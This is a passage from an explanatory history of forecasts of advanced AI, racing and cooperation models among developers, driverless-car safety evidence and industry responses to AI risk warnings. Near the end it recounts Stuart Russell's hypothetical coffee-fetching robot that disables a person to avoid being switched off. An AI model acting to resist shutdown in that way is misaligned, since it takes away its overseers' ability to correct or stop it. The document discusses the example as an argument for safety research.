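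Yudkowsky then gave examples of leading experts misjudging how close they were to a breakthrough. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky explained that "fifty years" often means only that the speaker cannot see how to do it, a feeling that can last until shortly before somebody succeeds. Everyone else has even less warning, because the timing of an invention depends on the people who know most; most of the world learned that nuclear weapons existed from the headlines about Hiroshima.

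AI researchers often pointed to how hard their work was, and Yudkowsky answered that their tools kept improving. He asked how long it took before one graduate student could do in a week anything the whole field had once been able to do with neural networks, and the most common answer was five years. But work at the frontier always feels hard, because researchers move on to harder problems as soon as the old ones become easy.

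Yudkowsky also doubted that people who confidently said AGI was far away were relying on any model of progress. At a conference where several famous researchers had agreed that it was, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered tentatively. One said that no robot would unload a dishwasher without breaking the dishes. The other chose Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. Programs were getting 50 or 60 percent of these right, and that researcher was confident they would not reach 80 or 90 percent. Yudkowsky thought that people who could rule things out for decades ought to have had two-year predictions ready. The 2016 survey, in which a change of wording moved the date by 77 years, seemed to him further evidence that experts were giving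 answers that sounded respectable.

Finally, every early sign would be open to argument, and Yudkowsky predicted that the disagreement would last almost until AGI arrived. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned more about how easy chess was for a machine than about how close AGI was. He expected this to keep happening, because machines would first master the impressive tasks whose difficulty people had most overestimated. AlphaGo used more general methods and worried him more, but he could not say that it meant AGI was ten years away, and he knew others would interpret it differently.

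He advised people who planned to work on alignment "later" to spend a couple of hours every six months devising the best scheme they could for aligning AGI, and to publish it even if it was bad. In his institute's early days, people who had promised to donate "next year" often made the same promise a year later.

### Calibration and canaries

Sarah Constantin, who worked on applications of machine learning and thought AGI was further away than Yudkowsky did, replied soon afterwards. She didn't dispute that there would be no fire alarm, and she thought useful safety work was already possible. But she disagreed that outsiders could infer almost nothing about how close AGI was. If a secret project were far ahead, she would expect published papers to surprise her mostly by how little they achieved. Instead, they achieved more than she expected about as often as they achieved less. She admitted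 that she gave contradictory answers when people pressed her for dates.

She was more confident of a narrower claim, that AGI would not arrive within five to ten years using only ideas published by 2017. To her, progress on standard tests seemed to come mostly from more computing power, and existing systems were very poor at applying what they had learned to a new problem. The ten-year period ends in 2027. The transformer, the design behind later language models, had appeared in a paper a few months before she wrote, though laboratories have since added a good deal to it. In 2026 people could not agree whether AGI had arrived, so it may never be clear whether she was right.

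The examples of Wright and Fermi don't prove that experts usually fail at forecasting technology. *Failures in technology forecasting?*, a 2020 reply by Michael Aird, points out that if Fermi gave a chain reaction a 10 percent chance, he may have been well calibrated, since events with a 10 percent chance happen one time in ten. To show that experts forecast badly, someone would have to collect many of their forecasts without selecting for famous failures. This objection matters less for deciding when to begin safety work, because a 10 percent chance of something very dangerous within a few years is already a reason to prepare.

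Oren Etzioni, whose survey of AI Fellows had found few who expected superintelligence soon, took up the challenge to name a sign in a 2020 article for MIT Technology Review. He proposed several, which he called canaries, after the birds that miners used to detect gas. The first was a machine that could set its own learning problems, as people do when they decide to learn to drive, notice that they park badly and practise parking. The second was a car that drives as well as a person in all conditions, and the third was an AI doctor that can interview patients and handle complications as well as read scans. The fourth was AI that could pass a limited version of the Turing test, such as a voice assistant that could hold a substantive conversation. When Etzioni told Amazon's Alexa that a trophy would not fit into his bag because it was too large, and asked what to do, it could not answer. He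 thought that until one of these signs appeared, worrying about superintelligence was a distraction from problems such as discrimination in credit scoring, and that once one did, there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do.

*Response to Oren Etzioni*, a rebuttal on LessWrong, accepts most of these signs but rejects his conclusion. It argues that a machine with a doctor's general abilities would already be close to human level, so this sign might appear too late to leave much time to prepare. Etzioni had compared preparing for unlikely superintelligence to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite punishment justifies acting on even a tiny probability. The *Response* replies that people insure their houses against fires that are far less likely than the early arrival of AGI.

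The disagreement comes down to two quantities. If a warning sign appears in year A, and safety work starts then and takes W years, safety readiness comes in year A + W. The safety lag is therefore

L = A + W − F,

where F is the year AGI becomes feasible. Waiting for the sign does no harm only if the sign comes at least W years before AGI. Etzioni assumed that W was small, since he thought the work consisted largely of off-switches and rules. He gave no figure for the time between a canary's death and AGI.

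The fourth of his warning signs, or "canaries", appeared first. By the end of 2022, less than three years after his article, ChatGPT could hold a substantive conversation on almost any topic. If alignment takes ten years of work and everyone had started at the end of 2022, safety work would be ready in 2032. Waymo's driverless taxis have since largely met the second sign in some cities, though not in all conditions. The other two are harder to judge.

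Yudkowsky was right that experts found the question hard, but the Winograd prediction, the only answer that is easy to check, seems to have come true. Two years after the conference, the best programs still scored below 80 percent, and according to a comment on the *Response*, GPT-2 reached only 71 percent in 2019.

### Do fire alarms work?

Grace (2021), the lead author of the 2016 survey, agreed with about half of Yudkowsky's essay but thought he was wrong about fire alarms. In *Beyond fire alarms* she described a televised repeat of the smoke experiment with a real alarm ringing. The person who was alone got up to investigate, but the people sitting with actors stayed put. In another demonstration, people heard an alarm and waited for somebody to tell them what to do. When a Woolworths shop in Britain caught fire in 1979, ten people died, all in the restaurant, where some customers had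 been unwilling to leave before they finished their meals or paid. The evidence is anecdotal, and some of it comes from Twitter posts, but it is enough to show that alarms do not reliably end this kind of inaction.

She suspected that when alarms do help, they do so by giving cautious people something objective to point to. If she looked for a fire because she smelled smoke, her housemates might think her foolish, but they would find it reasonable if an alarm had gone off. Other evidence can also give people a justification for acting cautiously.

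Grace thought Yudkowsky had left out how groups usually come to accept a danger. Evidence builds up, people argue about it, and a few risk embarrassment by speaking first, which makes it easier for others to follow. No single event persuaded everyone that the world is round, for example. She agreed that fear of seeming frightened probably makes this process too slow, and wanted people to correct for that bias in themselves and look for ways to reduce it in public discussion. Yudkowsky saw only a choice between acting on present evidence and waiting until it was too late, whereas Grace thought people could reasonably join in at different points as the evidence mounted.

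One comment on the LessWrong version of *Beyond fire alarms* replied that both could be right. Alarms may be rare for most dangers because nobody has paid to install them, and their rarity may be one reason societies handle those dangers badly. Grace's account also depends on how much time there is. Gradual persuasion convinced people of the Earth's shape over centuries, and she admitted that it did not look clearly adequate for the problem of AI.

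### ChatGPT and the mathematics of 2026

ChatGPT did more to convince people that AGI was near than machines' earlier victories at chess and Go, which had left most people unconvinced. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* notes that some people thought ChatGPT had some of the characteristics of an alarm, since public awareness and attention to safety both rose sharply after its release. Ord, in *Broad Timelines* (2026), reproduces a chart from the forecasting site Metaculus in which the average forecast of the time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 in five years. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed also moved their date for HLMI 13 years earlier.

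People interpreted ChatGPT differently. In the spring of 2023 the American senator Chris Murphy wrote that it had taught itself advanced chemistry, and warned, "Something is coming. We aren't ready." *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News*, a newsletter essay about the reaction to ChatGPT and its successor GPT-4, records a researcher's dismay at that message. Earlier, *AI fire alarm scenarios* had described a scenario in which AI overtakes people in one field after another at a moderate pace, and predicted "massive confusion about whether to be alarmed". It gave that scenario only a 15 percent chance, but the scenario describes the years after 2022 well.

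The mathematics results of 2026 left less room for dispute about what the machines had done, because a proof is either right or wrong and a computer can often check it. They also came decades earlier than expected by the survey respondents of 2016, who had placed original mathematics only just ahead of HLMI. That ordering would be reason for great alarm if it were reliable, but the same respondents had been far too optimistic about laundry folding, so it deserves little trust. A sceptic could also say that mathematics suits machines unusually well, because they can practise against a checker that gives clear feedback. Yudkowsky had expected people to say something like this about every achievement.

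Neither event was an alarm in Yudkowsky's sense, since neither produced agreement about how much time was left or what to do. He was right that disagreement would persist, but he had also expected opinion to stay much the same until very near the end, and it changed a great deal. Grace was closer to right about how opinion would move. Much as her account would suggest, ChatGPT made it respectable to say that AGI might be ten years away.

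### Planning for several dates at once

In March 2026, Ord put his median date for transformative AI at 2038. By this he meant AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that was doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress. The date was close to the 2040 he had taken from the survey for his first essay in 2014, but it left 12 years to plan for instead of 26. His 80 percent interval ran from 3 to 100 years away. He argued that nobody could justify a narrow range because experts who had studied the question carefully still disagreed.

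A single date hides this uncertainty. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, is well known for expecting powerful AI soon. The most likely year in his forecast was 2028, but he gave only a 27 percent chance that AI would match top experts at almost all cognitive tasks by then. His median was 2030, with a one-in-ten chance that it would take more than 25 years. Ord warned ministers against picking whichever date they liked from such a range. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year cannot plan as if it won't. Ord also thought governments could not wait for the uncertainty to end, because it would probably last until the events began.

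Ord wanted governments and universities to do more to prepare for early AI. He gave nearly the opposite advice to people who already worked on AI risk, because he thought they might be neglecting projects that take years to have an effect. He put the chance of transformative AI arriving within five years at 20 percent, so a book that needs five years to have an effect keeps 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have. An author should still write it if it would otherwise do more than 1.25 times as much good as the best quick alternative. The threshold rises further because, as Cotton-Barratt had argued, safety work is more neglected now than it will be later. Ord almost didn't write *The Precipice*, his own book on existential risk, because he feared that AGI was too close, and readers later told him that it had led them to work on such risks. He guessed that someone whose best option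 takes five to ten years to have an effect should stay with it about half the time.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note, adds a consideration that Cotton-Barratt's models left out. He treated the prevention of a catastrophe as equally valuable whenever AI came. But the world that survives may be better or worse depending on the date, so the value of preventing an AI takeover is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of the future that follows. The note compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. Its two authors each estimated four probabilities for every date: that society avoids extreme concentration of power, that it avoids other catastrophes, that people with good enough values have influence, and that they reflect well and can reach agreement with others. For 2027 and 2035, one author's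 figures were

0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50 = 0.21 and 0.80 × 0.96 × 0.65 × 0.55 = 0.27.

On those figures, preventing a takeover is worth about 29 percent more if AI comes in 2035. The other author's figures put it at 54 percent. Both authors ranked 2045 below 2035, mainly because they expected authoritarian governments to have more influence over AI by then. They had little confidence in these numbers and thought they might have ranked the dates differently on another day.

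They drew different conclusions for different people. A researcher who can start now should probably prepare for AI arriving by 2027, because one person can reduce the risk more while few others are working on it. A funder should probably plan for dates nearer 2035, since new organisations need time before they can use large sums well. People who want to improve the world that follows, rather than prevent a takeover, should perhaps plan for 2045. This answer is better than any single ratio, and it is consistent with Ord's 2014 view that the best time for work depends on the kind of work.

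### When to stop preparing

Bostrom's working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* asks when society should stop preparing and launch. It considers only the interests of people alive now, who will nearly all die within decades if nothing changes. Bostrom compares them to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have dangerous surgery, and when. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 years by curing ageing. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching gives a longer expected life whenever the risk P of killing everyone satisfies

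(1 − P) × 1,400 > 40, so P < 97 percent.

Waiting changes the result, because safety work can lower the risk in the meantime. Suppose P falls continuously at a rate s per year. Another year of preparation then lengthens expected life as long as

s × P > (1 − P)/40 − 1/1,400.

The left side is the risk that the year's safety work removes. The right side is the chance of dying that year and missing a successful launch, minus a small amount for the value of the year of ordinary life. If safety work cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, s is about 0.105 and the two sides are equal when P is 19 percent. The best policy in that case is to wait until the risk has fallen to 19 percent and then launch.

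| Yearly cut in risk | Launch once risk is down to | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow safety progress can favour an early launch, because waiting reduces the risk so little. These results are sensitive to assumptions about value. With a 50 percent risk and safety progress of 1 percent a year, discounting future years at 3 percent a year lengthens the best wait from zero to 29 years.

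In a more realistic version of the model, safety work goes slowly until AGI exists and then speeds up, because researchers can study the system itself. Bostrom assumes that the risk falls by 5 or 10 percent a year before then. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months and 25 percent a year for the next twelve. Together those sixteen months cut the risk nearly in half, as much as about 13 years of earlier work at 5 percent a year. The best strategy in the model is therefore often what Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI quickly and then pausing for a few months to a few years before full deployment.

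The recommendation depends heavily on the assumed burst of progress. If some safety work has to happen in sequence over many years, as Ord's idea of serial depth suggests, a short pause cannot replace an early start. The model also leaves out future generations, which Bostrom set aside for later work. Counting the people who would never be born makes extinction a far greater loss and a longer wait easier to justify.

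A planned pause also needs someone able to carry it out, and Bostrom lists many ways a pause could do harm. Development might move to less scrupulous companies or secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances dangerously fast once it ends. If the pause came too early, people could decide it had been pointless and refuse to stop again when it mattered.

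## Why systems were expected to be deployed before they were safe

People who expected a safety lag to end in unsafe deployment usually gave competition as the reason developers would not wait. Safety work takes time, and a laboratory that delays deployment to do it may lose to a faster competitor.

### A race between two laboratories

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this worry into a small mathematical model. Several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, which chance sets somewhere between zero and a maximum µ, and each chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

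c − s,

and the team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI then works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner's precautions matter.

Suppose a strong team has a capability of 0.9 and chooses a safety level of 0.8, for a score of 0.1. A weaker rival with a capability of 0.6 chooses a safety level of 0.3, scores 0.3 and wins. The chance of disaster is 70 percent, but it would have been 20 percent if the stronger team had won.

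The safety level each team chooses depends on what it wants. Each values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its *enmity* towards rivals. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

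In the simplest case nobody knows any team's capability, not even their own. Take two teams with µ = 1 that have both settled on the same level s, so that each wins half the time. One of them considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But in the half of cases that it would have won anyway, the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

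ε × s × e = ε / 2, so s = 1 / (2e).

At the maximum enmity of 1, both teams choose s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. At an enmity of 0.5, they choose complete safety and there is no risk. With n teams and any µ, the formula becomes s = µ / (e × n), up to a limit of 1.

The 50 percent risk is bad for the teams too. With e = 1, each team wins half the time and succeeds in half of its wins, so its expected payoff is 0.25. If both could bind themselves to complete safety, each would still win half the time and its payoff would double to 0.5, but neither gains by doing so alone.

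Knowing more about the competition increases the risk. Suppose every team knows every capability, the leader is 0.3 ahead of the second team, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the second team can win only by cutting its own to just under 0.3, for a payoff of about 0.3. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5), so the second team has no reason to cut. If the leader chose a higher safety level, the second team would undercut it. The leader's safety level is therefore its lead divided by enmity, and the risk rises as the lead shrinks. Between two teams with µ = 1, the average lead is a third, so at maximum enmity the average risk is two-thirds.

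The formulas in the paper give these risks of disaster when µ = 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, because it has little chance of winning otherwise. More teams generally mean more danger, but if µ is high and capabilities are private, extra teams lower the risk because the winner is less likely to be weak.

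A higher µ also makes the race safer, because skill then matters more relative to cutting corners. For two teams at maximum enmity, raising µ from 1 to 2 cuts the risk from 50 percent to zero when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and from 67 to 42 percent when every team knows every team's capability. Near µ = 0, when skill hardly matters, the teams abandon safety altogether. Armstrong and colleagues thought that outsiders could do little about µ, which depends mostly on the technology, but could reduce enmity by building trust and reduce the number of teams by encouraging them to merge.

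Nobody can measure e or µ for a real laboratory, so these percentages are not forecasts. The result also depends on strong assumptions. In the model, the first AI decides everything, so coming second is worth nothing except what a team gains from seeing a rival succeed. Every precaution slows a team down. The teams know how dangerous their own systems are, choose their precautions once, and never learn from a small accident. Only the disaster itself punishes a careless team, because the model has no customers who might refuse to buy, and no courts or inspectors.

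### Customers, courts and inspectors

Being first to market is also valuable in the drug industry, yet drug companies do not usually race to sell untested pills. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI, thought the most plausible explanation was that safety failures are expensive for companies in older industries (*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, 2019). Customers avoid products they know are dangerous, injured people sue, and regulators impose fines or bans. Companies may still compete by cutting back on safety, but these pressures keep it from falling below a level that most people accept. They thought AI companies faced the same pressures in a weaker form.

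Customers can punish companies only for dangers they know about. An airline passenger cannot inspect the aircraft's software, and neural networks are even harder to assess because their makers cannot fully explain what they do. An overconfident maker may also miss the danger. Often the person harmed is not the customer. If a court buys a biased program for predicting who will reoffend, for example, the defendant suffers. A company also cannot pay more in damages than it owns, so liability gives it too little reason to worry about the largest disasters. Regulators may act slowly or lack technical knowledge, and companies can move abroad. If one system suddenly put its owner years ahead of everyone else, lawsuits and lost sales would come too late to affect how carefully the owner built it.

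Askell and colleagues did not claim that a race was inevitable. The second company into a market can copy the first and learn from its mistakes, and some research suggests that latecomers often do better. AI development may also be a continuing effort to stay ahead, with no finishing line. In that case, companies deal with one another repeatedly, so each has a reason to build a reputation for keeping its word.

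To find out when companies would cooperate, they used a simple game in which each of two companies either develops its system carefully or cuts corners. Invented payoffs show how it works. A company gets 4 if both are careful, 0 if it alone is careful, 3 if it alone cuts corners, and 2 if both do. If it thinks its rival will be careful with probability p, then care is the better choice when

4p + 0 × (1 − p) > 3p + 2 × (1 − p), so p > 2/3.

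If a new liability law reduces the payoff for cutting corners alone from 3 to 2, the threshold falls to p > 1/2, so the company needs less trust in its rival before it will take care. Someone who wants cooperation can try to change trust or any of the four payoffs. Askell and colleagues suggested that companies correct exaggerated beliefs about how much their interests conflict, share safety research, let outsiders examine their work, and reward high standards.

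Their call for openness is compatible with the finding that knowledge makes a race more dangerous, because the dangerous knowledge in the race model is about capability, such as how close a rival is to finishing. Openness about precautions raises p without revealing who is ahead. In practice, a laboratory may find it hard to show its precautions without also revealing its capability.

Voluntary cooperation has a mixed record. Askell and colleagues noted that the American nuclear industry's scheme, in which operators inspect one another's plants, has a better reputation than the American chemical industry's equivalent. This may be because the nuclear scheme has an agreement with a government regulator, which can monitor it and impose penalties.

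### How many miles prove that a car is safe

Self-driving cars were the period's best test of these ideas, because many companies were competing for a large reward and a careless one could kill people. Ford said in August 2016 that it would have fully driverless cars carrying passengers for hire by 2021, and General Motors said in November 2017 that it would launch such a service in 2019. The machine learning researchers surveyed in 2016 were only a little more cautious, giving even odds that a machine could drive a truck within ten years.

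Nobody knew how a company could show by those dates that its cars were safe. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the American research institute RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove it on the road. American drivers were causing 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles, so the chance of a death in any one mile was F = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. If a driverless car is exactly that dangerous, its chance of covering n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ. For 95 percent confidence that the car is no worse than a human driver, n has to be so large that a car no better than a human would have only a 5 percent chance of a clean record:

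(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the distance. If Ford had started such a test on the day of its announcement, it would have finished in early 2029. Google's 55 cars, the leading fleet of the time, had driven 1.3 million miles in six years, less than half a percent of the distance.

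Even 275 million miles is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. To estimate the death rate to within 20 percent, a company would have to observe about 96 deaths. At the human death rate, the same hundred cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a company could show in a few million miles that its cars injure no more people than human drivers do. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale. They wanted new testing methods, and regulations that could change as evidence came in.

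A year later Kalra and another colleague, David Groves, found that waiting for the evidence could cost lives. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 possible futures they modelled. In one, Americans can buy driverless cars from 2020, when the cars are only 10 percent safer than an average driver. The cars improve with experience until they are about 90 percent safer in 2035, and they save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators insist on near-perfection, and the cars arrive in 2040 and save 580,000 lives by 2070. Early introduction saved more lives in the long run in all 500 futures.

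This argument depends on the cars improving faster when more of them are on the road. It also leaves out public reaction, which Kalra acknowledged could bring the industry to a halt after a single bad crash. The right time to introduce the cars, she thought, was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". (Her husband ran a company that was developing driverless vehicles. RAND disclosed this and said that he had no influence on the work.)

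The two studies are hard to act on together. A regulator who wanted to admit cars that were 10 percent safer would have to confirm that they were, which by the first study's method would take about 22 billion miles of driving, or a thousand years for a fleet of a hundred cars. Americans together drive that far in less than three days. Road deaths could therefore confirm a small improvement in safety only after the cars were in very wide use. This may be acceptable for cars, since each crash does limited harm and engineers can learn from it.

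### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was travelling at 45 miles an hour and detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when it was still more than 100 metres away. It kept tracking her, but its software never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path.

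By the time the software determined that a crash was imminent, the braking that Uber's system allowed could no longer prevent it. Uber had designed the car not to brake hard just to reduce the force of an unavoidable collision, and relied on the person in the driver's seat to intervene. She was looking at her phone until about a second before the impact. The car was a Volvo with its own collision warning and emergency braking, but Uber had switched both off without fully replacing them.

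The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators, and doing too little about *automation complacency*, people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. It attributed these failings to Uber's inadequate safety culture. The NTSB listed two other contributing factors: the pedestrian's decision to cross away from a crosswalk, possibly under the influence of drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The federal government had published three versions of its policy on automated vehicles, but none included a way to evaluate a driving system.

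The investigators did not list competition among the causes, so the crash does not prove that competition leads to deaths. But it illustrates some of the weaknesses that Askell and colleagues described. The victim was not a customer, and the authorities knew too little about the system to judge the risk in advance. The crash also showed that a human supervisor, the safeguard Uber relied on most, was a poor substitute for a car that could stop by itself.

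### The slow arrival of driverless cars

In the race model, cutting safety helps a team to win. The American robotaxi business has mostly not followed this pattern. General Motors' Cruise launched a commercial service in San Francisco in 2022, then withdrew its fleet after its handling of an accident in autumn 2023 (Fortune, 2024). In 2026 Waymo was well ahead of its remaining American rivals. According to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*, Amazon's Zoox was still running pilot services, and Tesla's service operated only in Austin, with safety staff in most of its cars. Waymo had also started earlier than most of its rivals and had a very rich parent company, so caution alone does not explain its lead.

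Waymo opened its service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). In February 2026 it was providing about 400,000 paid rides a week and aiming for a million by the end of the year (Claims Journal, *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026*, 2026; InsideEVs). By mid-November it was providing a little over half a million.

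Waymo's cars had by then driven more than 270 million miles without a driver, almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock had calculated. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's claim that its cars had 95 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than comparable human drivers. Waymo puts the difference at 55 crashes, which implies that its cars had about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58.

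This is strong evidence that the cars rarely hurt anyone seriously, but RAND described a somewhat different test, which requires a record without deaths and compares the cars with drivers on every kind of American road. Waymo's cars keep to urban areas the company has mapped in advance, as Quartz (2026) notes. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo also keeps changing its software and vehicles, so the older miles may be weak evidence about the cars now on the road. And Waymo drove many of these miles with paying passengers, so much of the evidence came after the cars were deployed.

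Regulators restricted Waymo despite its good record. On 5 November 2026 three of its cars drove into a closed construction zone on a California freeway, and in a separate incident one tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. Nobody was hurt. Six days later the state's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and banned it, and the company stopped carrying passengers on freeways in its other cities too. Waymo had already suspended and changed its freeway service once that year, after similar incidents in May. Reimer thought self-driving cars would have to be far safer than human drivers before the public widely accepted them.

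Driverless cars were on sale in 2026 but far from mass deployment. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, according to Kalra and Paddock, and at that rate they cover Waymo's 270 million miles in about 50 minutes.

### The fast arrival of chatbots

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The bank UBS estimated that it had about 100 million monthly users by January, and by 2026 more than a billion people were using AI. The forecasters who had used electricity as a precedent would have expected deployment on this scale to take decades.

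ChatGPT's success also set off something like the race that Armstrong and colleagues had modelled. Google had a comparable system that it had not opened to the public, and it released its own chatbot, Bard, in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT. In 2020, outsiders had to apply to OpenAI to use GPT-3.

The conditions that Askell and colleagues set out in 2019 explain much of the difference between cars and chatbots.

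| | Driverless cars | Chatbots in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| A typical failure | A crash, which people notice at once and can trace to the maker | A false or harmful answer, which may go unnoticed |
| Cost of one mistake | Possibly a life | Usually little, if the user checks the answer |
| Standard for comparison | Human drivers' record of deaths and injuries | None that people agreed on |
| Permission to operate | Needed in California, and the state can withdraw it | Not needed in the United States |
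| Serving more people | More vehicles, and maps of new cities | More computing power |

The harm a mistake could do probably mattered most. A chatbot that gives a wrong answer one time in twenty can still save its users a lot of work, but nobody would buy a self-driving car that crashed on one trip in twenty. A car has to be very reliable before it is worth selling, so much of the delay came from engineers being unable to build a good enough car, and only part from companies holding back one that was ready. In the race model's terms, a carmaker that reduces safety also reduces the capability it is trying to sell.

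Law mattered too. California could ban Waymo from freeways after incidents in which nobody was hurt, because the company needed the state's permission to drive on them. In 2022 no American agency had to approve a chatbot before its release. Customers applied little pressure for safety, since they could judge whether an answer was useful much more easily than whether the system was safe. Some of the harms that worried Askell and colleagues, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, are so widespread that no victim could easily sue a particular company.

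Because software costs little to copy, a quick release then led to mass use. Anyone with an internet connection in a country that OpenAI served could use ChatGPT for free on the first day, whereas Waymo took more than two years to expand to 14 cities after opening its San Francisco service to the general public.

OpenAI had done some safety work on ChatGPT despite moving quickly. It had trained the chatbot on people's ratings of its answers, which made it both more helpful and less likely to produce offensive text. Some of the work that made the chatbot safer also made it popular, which counts against the race model's assumption that every precaution slows a team down. But customers reward only safety they can see. They have much less reason to pay for protection against a rare disaster that would mostly harm other people, so the assumption is more plausible for that kind of safety.

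Rare disasters are also the hardest to test for, by the same arithmetic that applies to cars. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one conversation in a billion contributes to a catastrophe, a company would need about three billion conversations in which none did. A service with a billion users could reach that number within days, but only by exposing its users and everyone else to the risk being measured. The company would have to repeat the test for each new model. The test also assumes that somebody would recognise a harmful conversation afterwards, which is far harder than recognising a car crash.

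## How companies responded to the warnings

Competition gave companies a reason to deploy early, but their leaders could still choose how to respond to the warnings. They could dismiss the danger, pay for research on it, publish principles, promise to stop competing with a safer rival, or hold a product back. The last two could bring a company large losses, and the best-known examples of both before 2021 came from OpenAI.

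### Reasons not to worry

In 2015 Andrew Ng, chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he accepted that dangerous AI might appear in hundreds or thousands of years, but said he did not know how to work productively on something so distant. He thought human-level AI would need very different algorithms, because translation programs had been trained on more English and Chinese than anyone could read in a lifetime and still translated worse than people did. He worried more about lost jobs, and he was still making the Mars comparison about killer robots a year later, as Higginbotham reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (2016).

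Ng was soon proved wrong about whether researchers could work productively on AI safety. In June 2016, Amodei, who had recently worked under Ng at Baidu, and his colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which described five problems that researchers could study on existing systems. Ng's timescale of centuries also looks far too long compared with the forecasts informed people were making by 2026.

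Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, was more concerned about the harm that caution could do. In July 2017 Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and had co-founded OpenAI, told American state governors that AI was "the greatest risk we face as a civilization" (Vanian, 2017, *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk’s View of Artificial Intelligence… Again*). Zuckerberg, answering questions online, called doomsday scenarios "pretty irresponsible". He argued that anyone who wanted to slow AI down was arguing against safer cars and better diagnoses for the sick (World Economic Forum, 2017, *Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk have argued about the future of AI*). Musk replied two days later that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited".

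RAND's modelling and Waymo's safety record later suggested that Zuckerberg had a point about cars. But he treated AI as a single technology that advances faster or slower as a whole, when a company can sell better braking software while holding back a general system that nobody knows how to control. Zuckerberg agreed that people should be careful about what they build and how, but he proposed no particular check.

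Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, thought the danger would be easy to avoid. In September 2019, he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an article in Scientific American, that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate because the two went together in human evolution. They reasoned that because machines had not evolved, they had no survival instinct and would serve whatever goals people set.

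Stuart Russell answered that a machine needs no such instinct to resist being switched off. A transcript of their exchange, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, records his example of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. The robot has a button that disables a person who might switch it off on the way. If the reward is 1 and the 
probability of being switched off is p, the robot's expected reward is 1 − p if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it, so it presses the button whenever p is greater than zero.

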